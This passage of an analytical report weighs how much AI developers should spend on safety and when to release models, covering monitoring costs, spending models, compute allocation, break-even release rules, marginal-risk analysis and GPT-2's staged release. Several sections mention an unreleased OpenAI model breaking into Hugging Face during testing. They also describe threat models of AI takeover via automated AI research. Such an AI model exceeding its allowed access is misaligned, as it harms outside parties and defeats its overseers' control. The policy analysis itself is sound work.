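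Monitoring also uses computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's newer monitoring examines every token, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power required. If that overhead applied to all work, a fixed stock of chips would do about 17 percent less work other than monitoring.

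In August 2026 OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as one called Sol. It was already monitoring its upcoming Astra model whenever the model was used with tools. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face during testing because it had underestimated what the model could do. A low estimate of q had made the safeguard look unnecessary. If such mistakes are common, developers should also guard against dangers that their own estimates put somewhat below the line.

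### How much to spend in total

So far the total amount of effort has been fixed. Jones applies a version of the marginal rule to how much society should spend on lowering the risk that AI kills everyone. In his model, people divide their income for a period of several years between consumption and reducing this risk. At the end of the period, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Spending is at its best level when another dollar would do as much good by lowering the risk as it would if people consumed it. Jones rearranges this condition into

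s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, δ is the probability of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the earlier terms, η is tractability and δ × v is importance. There is no counterpart to u, because the model covers everybody's spending at once and leaves nobody else to do the work.

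American policymakers commonly value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so v is around 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the right-hand side equals 0.018, which suggests spending nearly 2 percent of income.

This is a rough lower figure, and Jones's full calculation gives more. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. Jones gives future generations no weight in these figures. Counting as many future people as are alive today, each with a whole life ahead, raises the baseline result to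 29.5 percent.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The average optimal share was 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was justified in 65 percent of the runs, but in 33 percent the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. By his approximate test, spending nothing is optimal when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, expressed in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With an initial risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be 0.3, so spending nothing would be optimal.

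The 65 percent depends on the ranges Jones chose for his inputs, so it should not be read as the probability that large spending is justified. He drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent, for example, and the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 99 percent. The second range is especially hard to defend or dispute, because nobody has observed how the risk of extinction responds to spending. Whatever the exact ranges, if the risk is around 1 percent and spending can remove a good part of it, standard values for human life justify very large sums without counting distant generations.

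In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the optimal amount at 1 percent of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year, and called the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That target is for the whole country and doesn't specify how much AI companies should pay. Even a government willing to spend that much might struggle to find enough good projects in the first year.

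Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They estimate what society would pay every year, forever, to get the benefits of transformative AI with no existential risk. Even at the very low probability of doom suggested by the prominent AI scientist Yann LeCun, it would pay at least 10 percent of consumption. They infer that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But they assume that the payment removes the risk completely, so their estimate measures the value of a solution without showing whether spending could produce one. Jones's estimate is more useful for setting a budget because it allows for the possibility that spending achieves little.

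### What developers spend and what others propose

Several proposals avoid such estimates by fixing a share in advance. Gan cites two examples. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require AI companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, perhaps starting at 5 percent and later rising to 25.

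There is little public information on actual allocations to compare with these numbers. According to Gan, Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. Safety research therefore took less than 6 percent of the company's total compute, and its share may have been below even the AI Futures Project's starting level. OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had already secured, and a company whose stock of chips grows quickly could keep such a promise while the safety share of its total compute shrinks. Gan points out that the accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no amount.

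Setting aside a fixed share of resources for safety work is crude, because the value of additional work depends on the model and on what researchers have already learned. It also doesn't settle which problems to study. Its advantage is that a company can't use a low estimate of the risk to justify doing less.

A company could still meet the requirement by relabelling ordinary research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find safety and capability research very hard to tell apart, since most projects will mix the two. It proposes that companies publish the code and results of all work done with the reserved compute, unless auditors approve an exception. A company that used this compute to build better models would then pay the full cost and share the gains with every competitor. But companies might keep their most advanced models and code out of the safety experiments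 for fear of leaks, which would make the results less relevant to the systems that matter most.

### Where extra safety compute comes from

Chips used for safety research cannot do something else at the same time, so the value of the next unit also depends on what it displaces. Gan models a laboratory that can take the extra compute from its customers or from research that makes its models more capable. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. At first 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The danger in any month is

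λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of spending time at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each step upwards, and S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. Whenever S rises by about 0.69, all later danger halves. Gan assumes that half of the initial learning about safety needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

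If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, the safety share can rise to 14.8 percent throughout, and the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI falls from 75 percent to 58 percent. If the same sacrifice is concentrated near the beginning, the chance falls to 51 percent. This is because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and customers lose less while chips are scarcer and models are less useful.

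Taking the compute from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished. If customers can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the research is finished, taking all the extra safety compute from them now causes a smaller loss in Gan's baseline. Otherwise, capability research should contribute as well.

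The case for taking extra safety compute from capability research is also stronger when that research already uses most of the compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. In Gan's model, if capability research's share is above 64 percent, the extra compute should come from there regardless of how much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take its extra safety compute from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share for research alone could be below 64 percent.

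The risk percentages deserve little trust. The initial 75 percent comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, customer-funded safety work concentrated early lowers it to 14 percent, and the 63.5 percent threshold stays the same. The threshold depends much more on how quickly customers' gains from additional compute diminish, and Gan treats that rate as a choice about how to value their services.

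Gan also tested how much risk would increase if a regulator fixed the shares before knowing how safety research works. Uncertainty about the research's productivity added at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the same level of sacrifice. Uncertainty about whether the research also makes models more capable added up to 5.9 points when customers could use all the freed compute. A developer choosing between safety projects therefore has reason to ask whether each one would also make models more capable. For example, a method that makes models easier to steer may prevent accidents but also help the company build the next, more dangerous model sooner, and an estimate of r should include both effects.

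## The case for releasing when expected benefits exceed expected harms

Once a team has finished a model and its safeguards, the developer has to decide when to release it. On the simplest view, it should do so as soon as the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, and wait longer only if waiting would do more good than harm. People who hold this view accept that a release can hurt someone, but argue that a delay can too.

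### Why delay isn't automatically cautious

If a model would help doctors catch a disease earlier, delaying its release from March to June means that some patients will die who would have lived. Nobody will know who those patients were, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted fraud can go to the police and the newspapers. A calculation of expected net benefit includes both losses on the same terms, so a developer can't avoid responsibility for harm just by withholding a model.

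Delaying a release also delays what the developer would learn from users. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive in one jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did when it first held back GPT-2. The company now expects continuous progress, in which the best preparation for the next system is experience with the current one.

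*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, strengthened its monitoring and restored limited access. This is good evidence that testing misses faults, but weaker evidence for public release, because a small, closely watched group of employees was enough to find them.

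Iterative deployment is also supposed to help society adapt. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* claims that it brought people into the debate about AI more effectively than if they had not used the tools themselves. But releasing models in stages helps people adapt only if the steps are small and leave time to respond. A school that has just rewritten its exams for one model gains little from early access to the next. This argument can therefore support a slower release schedule as well as an earlier one.

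### Public release and internal use

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues for earlier release from a more pessimistic starting point. The fear is that an AI with goals no human shares, or a few people in control of one, could take over the world. The decisive moment would probably come inside the company, when a model takes over AI research and shapes the goals of its successors. Delaying the public release of a later model would then be too late. It would also widen the gap between the models insiders use and those everyone else can examine, which leaves society less prepared and concentrates power. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, and no delay in public release could have prevented that harm.

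The post concludes that a developer shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. A footnote even suggests that companies should release a model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for that research themselves. This is not a general argument for speed. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed slowing research so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not arrive until 2040.

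The author also concedes that once models can contribute to catastrophic misuse, delaying their release probably lowers that risk in the short term. Over roughly one to five years, the effect is less clear, because release also helps defenders and reveals what the models can do. Public release lets competitors use a model in their own AI research or train on its outputs, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback. Delaying release might also be a first step towards slowing development.

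The author tentatively thinks that the benefits of release outweigh the harms, and that Anthropic should have released its Claude Mythos model soon after training it. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for four months when the post appeared. This judgement depends on the author's belief that Mythos posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. Readers who think it did pose such a risk can accept the general argument and still approve of the delay.

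### The break-even rule

Suppose a model would bring total benefits of B if the developer released it now, with a chance p₀ of causing a loss of H. A delay of m months loses b units of benefit a month but lowers the chance of the loss to p₁. The expected net benefit is B − p₀H without the delay and B − mb − p₁H with it. The second is larger when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > m × b

The developer should therefore delay only if delay reduces expected harm by more than the benefits lost in the meantime. The total benefit, B, is not part of this comparison, so even a model's enormous promise counts against a short delay only to the extent that people lose part of it by waiting.

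In an invented example, a model brings 10 units of benefit a month and has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 2,000. Three more months of work on safeguards would cut that chance to 0.4 percent. The delay would reduce expected harm from 40 units to 8, saving 32, but forgo 30 units of benefit. The developer should therefore wait, though the margin is only 2 units. If the same work took three and a half months, or left a risk of 0.6 percent, immediate release would be better.

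The calculation assumes that the three months of benefit are lost for good. This is right if a better model will replace this one on a fixed date. If people would use the model for 20 months whenever it came out, the delay only shifts those 20 months. With future benefits discounted by 1 percent a month, the delay then loses about 5 units instead of 30, and waiting is clearly better. In real cases, a delay often postpones some benefits and eliminates others. A student can still take a course three months later, but a patient may die before the cure is available.

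Uncertainty about the probability does not by itself change the answer. Suppose the 2 percent is an average because the developer thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 percent, and the extra work would remove four fifths of the risk either way. The delay prevents 8 units of expected harm in the first case and 56 in the second, which still averages 32. But the developer should release at once in the first case and wait in the second. If it could find out which case it was in before deciding, it would gain 26 units half the time, or 13 on average, compared with 2 from waiting in both cases. A quick test that distinguished the two cases would therefore be worth up to 11 units.

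The example also shows how precise an estimate the developer needs to apply the rule. If the work removes four fifths of the risk, waiting breaks even at a starting probability of 1.875 percent. A developer that can only place the probability between 1 and 3 percent can't yet tell whether to release or wait.

### Waiting for information

When a release is irreversible and more information is coming, a positive expected net benefit is no longer enough to justify it. In the first worked example, a model provides 10 units of benefit a month for 20 months, but causes 250 units of harm a month if it proves dangerous. With a 3 percent chance of danger, publishing its weights has an expected net benefit of 194 − 144 = +50, which is better than never publishing.

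Now suppose that one more month in the laboratory would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer gives up a month of benefits, publishes the weights only if the model is harmless, and can expect 0.97 × 190, or about +184. Waiting is worth the additional 134 units because the developer can cancel the release if the model is dangerous.

Even a poor test could justify the month's delay, because waiting gives up only 2.5 units of expected benefit, net of expected harm. Catching just one in fifty dangerous models would be enough, provided the test never raised a false alarm.

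If the developer learns nothing during the month, though, the delay is just a loss. Waiting is also worth less when the developer can withdraw the model after release, because it can learn from actual use and stop. The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether people discover a technology's harms by studying it or by using it.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If this "disaster" happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, and becomes more optimistic as time passes without one. For instance, if there is initially a 10 percent chance that a disaster is coming,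 and a coming disaster has an even chance of striking each year, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 5 percent after one year without a disaster and 1.4 percent after three.

A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would use the new technology in a sector when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and L is the resulting loss, including both the damage and the output of the old technology. The left side grows as the new technology pulls ahead, and μ shrinks as long as nothing goes wrong. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors with the least potential for damage. Under fairly weak conditions, it speeds up only once people are reasonably sure that no disaster will come.

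Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology should often be adopted more slowly if it is improving faster. They assume that damage is proportional to the technology's capability, so faster progress means larger damage later. Faster progress also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. It can speed adoption at first, because it widens the new technology's lead, but after some point it always slows adoption. This result holds only if damage exceeds the technology's benefits after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman advise interpreting their conclusions with caution.

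In their model, learning takes time but doesn't require anybody to use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. The economist Joshua Gans shows how much the conclusions depend on this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nothing is learned without adoption.

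Suppose AI brings 10 units of benefit per period, there is a 35 percent chance that it also does 40 units of damage per period, and benefits in the second period count for 90 percent as much as those in the first. Full adoption then has an expected first-period result of 10 − 14 = −4. But it reveals the truth, and with a probability of 65 percent society can go on to enjoy the second period safely, which is worth 0.65 × 9 = 5.85 today. The total is +1.85, so it makes sense to accept an expected loss in order to learn. This holds as long as the chance of damage is below

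(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

with b for the benefit, d for the damage and δ for the weight of the second period, or about 39 percent here. Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoff formula implies a plus.

The example assumes that society can stop using AI after bad news. Gans compares the best first-period adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything. "Optimists" are people who would adopt AI on their current beliefs, and "pessimists" are those who would not:

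| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Which row applies depends on the hazard. A laboratory can test whether a model explains how to make a toxin, but it can't easily find out whether students will lose motivation or how a social media algorithm will change people's behaviour over several years. Gans expects learning from use to matter most for harms like these.

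His model is a poor guide to catastrophes because it assumes that society survives the first period well enough to use what it has learned. It also assumes that the amount learned depends on the scale of adoption. But OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that limited use can reveal a lot. If that is common, a developer can get much of the information from a small release and avoid most of the early harm.

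### Self-driving cars as a test case

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the US policy research organisation RAND, examines a release decision in which people could die whether self-driving cars are introduced early or late. It describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to compare the two choices in 500 scenarios. More than 37,000 people had died on US roads in 2016.

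In one scenario, self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of miles travelled after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In a second scenario, regulators insist on near-perfect cars, which don't go on sale until 2040. Drivers adopt these faster, and they account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved an estimated 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

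The full report, *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), tested waiting until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer than human drivers. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths in any of the conditions it explored. At best, deaths were about equal, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early introduction saved more lives in most scenarios but not all.

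The case for early release is most persuasive here, partly because the early cars are already safer than what they replace, whereas an AI developer often doesn't know whether its model would reduce or increase harm at first. The cars also improve by driving, so waiting delays the improvement. And a bad crash kills a few people, so the manufacturer has a chance to correct the fault before the total becomes catastrophic. Where an AI model resembles the cars in these respects, as a tool for spotting billing errors might, the RAND result is a good reason not to wait for perfection. The result is much less useful for deciding whether to release a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

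Kalra did not recommend introducing the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better and nearly perfect, and warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of any outcome. Researchers also had no accepted way to establish how safe a car was before it came into wide use. Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, though RAND stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report. The report's figures are projections based on assumptions about safety and adoption, and its early scenario wrongly assumed that consumers could buy such a car in 2020.

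### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to a much larger decision. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent medicine might save most of them.

In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33 percent.

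The comparison changes once people can wait for safer AI. Bostrom's formula implies that they should launch when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. This is another form of the break-even rule: beyond that point, further safety work saves fewer expected years of life than people lose by waiting. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, P is about 19 percent. It would then be worth waiting a little over nine years if the initial risk were 50 percent, about eight months if it were 20 percent, and not at all if it were 5 percent.

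Bostrom also considers cases where safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He often finds it best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. When safety tests are available, he finds that the developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He stresses that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving development to less scrupulous actors, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

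Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom never mentions consent.

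In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away nearly every moral and practical problem and that people would quote it to argue for speed anyway. A commenter, apparently Bostrom, replied that he did not endorse the narrow perspective as the whole truth and was examining one part of a complicated ethical question at a time.

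Examining one part of a question is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Bostrom's 97 percent figure depends heavily on which part he chose. Extinction would also prevent every future life, and giving those lives much weight could push the acceptable risk far below his figures. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier timing model, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. People who agree on every probability could therefore choose very different launch dates.

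### Rare catastrophes and unequal risks

A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the sum. If the break-even example also included a one in 10,000 chance of losing a million units, that chance alone would add 100 units of expected harm to the 40 from the original danger. If the three months of safety work also removed four fifths of this risk, waiting would prevent 112 units of expected harm instead of 32, and the decision would no longer be close. If the true chance is one in 10 million, it adds only 0.1 units and makes no difference, but no available test can tell these two probabilities apart.

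Defenders of the rule can answer that leaving the catastrophe out amounts to setting its probability at zero, which is also a guess, and usually a worse one. They can add that the case for delay depends on how much it would reduce the danger, not on how large the danger is, and that waiting with no plan for using the time may not reduce it at all. If *Beware delaying public deployment* is right, delay could even increase the danger. These are good answers to the objection that the rule ignores catastrophes, but they don't make the rule more precise. If a developer's decision would reverse within the range of plausible probabilities, the developer can't claim that the calculation made the decision.

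Developers may also count only the harms they can prove. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought *How we think about safety and alignment* subtly pushed the company towards releasing models unless incontrovertible evidence showed an immediate danger. That standard would violate the break-even rule, under which a 2 percent chance of harm counts as 2 percent even if no one can prove the danger. OpenAI's text doesn't state such a standard. It acknowledges that a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits, and that the company might then restrict the model to trusted users or release only the tools it has developed. But the text gives no figure for when risks would become unacceptable, so Brundage's worry about how the company would apply it is fair.

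The other main objection is that the people who gain from a release are often not the ones who bear its risks. In the break-even example, society gains 2 units by waiting. Suppose the developer collects a fifth of the benefits and would pay for a twentieth of the harm. Waiting then costs it 6 units of income and saves it 1.6 units in payments for harm, so it will want to release immediately. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the new technology too quickly for the same reason. They find that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. Where such taxes are impractical, it can still help to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

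Someone who accepts the rule can reply that it requires counting everyone's gains and losses, so a company that counts only its own is misapplying the rule. Delay also affects people unequally. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make his launch dates earlier. But larger total gains don't compensate the people who lose, some of whom never agreed to take the risk. Consent alone can't decide whether to release either, because the people whom a delay would harm haven't agreed to the delay.

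Making developers pay for the damage their models do would bring their interests closer to everyone else's, but *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a problem with this remedy too. A company facing such liability may hold back public releases while still using the same models internally, where they seldom harm outsiders directly. If the post's main argument is right, the most dangerous use would then continue as before.

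## The case for counting only the risk a release adds

A developer that weighs benefits against harms has to estimate both. On a narrower view, the developer is responsible only for harm that would not have happened with existing tools, and may release the model if that harm is small. Expected net benefit also excludes harm that would have happened anyway, but on the narrower view a low marginal risk is sufficient reason to release, so the developer doesn't have to prove that its model will do much good.

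There are good reasons to count only the risk a release adds. Almost any useful general tool would fail a test that counted all the harm people do with it. Chemistry textbooks can help poisoners, but removing one textbook from a library full of them protects nobody and inconveniences students. Similarly, if anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one doesn't take that model away from criminals, and honest users lose whatever is better about the new one, such as a lower price.

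"Somebody else would have done it" is not always an excuse. Most people would blame a dealer who knowingly sold a gun to a murderer, even if the shop next door would have sold him one. A defender of counting only added risk can answer that a developer releases a model to millions of people without knowing who will misuse it, which is closer to selling kitchen knives. That is a fair answer for ordinary misuse, provided similar tools really are available elsewhere. A developer that appeals to existing tools should be able to show that they work about as well and that the people it is worried about could use them.

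### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for doing this, one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing risks and defences.
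5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and reached opposite conclusions. The first was the use of open models to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. The second was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make these with Photoshop, and an earlier automated tool on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and someone with no skill could then use the adapted model.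 The researchers found that the marginal risk was considerable and that people had been harmed. Because the models run on an ordinary laptop, they thought it more realistic to act against the adapted models and the distribution of the images than to stop image models from spreading.

The low estimate for software flaws applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026, so applying the estimate to current models would require repeating the analysis.

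Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. A study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information is on the internet. Such a study shows neither that the model adds risk nor that the added risk is low. Much of the dispute is therefore about who has to supply the missing evidence. If critics must prove added harm to block a release, the developer can publish whenever nobody has done the research, but requiring the developer to prove there is no added harm may prevent nearly all releases.

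The procedure can't settle a release decision alone, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It offers no way to weigh added benefits against added risks, leaves out what people lose if a developer withholds a model, and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They also point out that the baseline may be hypothetical, such as the same model behind an API. An analyst who uses that baseline has to check whether the API's safeguards work rather than assume that a closed release is safe.

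The US government adopted the marginal approach the same year. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), written in response to an executive order that required an analysis of open weights, recommended monitoring them without mandatory restrictions. NTIA acknowledged that its evidence was weak. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's statement that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly what the models will be able to do.

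NTIA therefore wanted the government to collect more evidence and keep restrictions available for later. According to a summary by the Benton Institute, this evidence would include how long open models take to match new abilities of the leading closed ones. That lag indicates how long a developer could keep an ability out of general circulation by not publishing the model's weights. A developer can accept NTIA's advice to the government against legal restrictions and still withhold a particular model, because the advice doesn't imply that every open release is safe.

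### GPT-2

The first well-known attempt to hold back a language model depended on marginal risk. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, which the company had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. When researchers gave it the opening of a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story for several paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use such models maliciously to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It published a paper, some of the code and a much smaller version, and described this as an experiment.

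*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, gives the fullest history of the episode and draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior OpenAI employee told him about generating fake news on Brexit from a laptop in an airport and being alarmed by how good it was. Staff also wanted to set a precedent for caution before models became really dangerous. They were in a hurry because Google researchers had just listed the generation of "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model, and if someone else released that ability first, OpenAI would have little left to withhold.

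Critics used the same reasoning against the decision. On one standard test GPT-2 was only slightly better than the previous best model, and its methods were mainstream, so they expected others to reproduce it quickly. Shevlane notes that concentrating on what was new also meant that one risk hardly featured in the debate. GPT-2 could have helped with automated surveillance of text, but earlier models were about as good at the relevant tasks. Setting that risk aside was reasonable for a decision about GPT-2, but it meant that a risk common to all these models was no reason to withhold any of them.

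OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The February version had 117 million parameters, or 8 percent of the full model according to MIT Technology Review. A version with 345 million came next, followed by one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May OpenAI began to call this a "staged release", meant to leave time to study each version before releasing the next. Four outside research groups studied how readily people believe digital disinformation, how extremists could use GPT-2, how biased it was, and how to detect its writing. In August OpenAI said that their findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, could still change its plan for the largest model.

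Other people were already building similar models. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model designed to write fake news. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team held back the largest version but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after doing little more than searching for their names online. The team had also trained a detector for machine-written news, which Grover's lead author considered a sufficient defence.

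In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI's policy team explained the possible misuses to him, but he was still inclined to publish. He gave up the plan after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the direct harm would be small but argued that the field needed a habit of caution before more powerful models arrived. Leahy didn't want to be the person who broke that habit. His model later turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, but the argument that persuaded him still matters because none of the six steps would include a release's effect on how other developers behave.

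On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model with 1.5 billion parameters that performed nearly as well as the original. They had used $500,000 of free computing power from Google, but Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen subject or style, and the Grover team released its largest version. The senior OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

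By then OpenAI had found that the feared machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms. This is some evidence that the smaller releases did little harm, but not that the delay was pointless. OpenAI could observe only what people did with the versions it had released, and it might easily have missed misuse by people who hid it. No one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

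Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success. About four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full model. Several companies cooperated, including Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21, which thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but deferred to its caution. Companies can withhold models because their managers can stop employees from publishing. Universities rarely have that power over their researchers, who advance their careers by publishing. The field also has hundreds of separate organisations. Google and the chip company Nvidia wanted people to train large models on their hardware, and Google's free computing power made most of the copies of GPT-2 possible.

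OpenAI made the problem worse by giving outsiders so little access. The Grover team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models when they could not do so properly. OpenAI had also published code that Leahy described as about 80 percent of what he needed. A developer can therefore prompt and help others to build the substitutes that make its restrictions pointless. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, took over 100 times as much computing power to train, and others took much longer to replicate it. OpenAI offered it through an API, which let researchers study it without obtaining the weights.

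For a developer that counts only added risk, the right decision about GPT-2 changed during the year. In February, withholding it kept a new ability out of circulation, at least for a while. OpenAI withheld the full model for about ten more weeks after the Brown students' release, but by then anyone could get a model nearly as good.

### Testing gpt-oss at its worst

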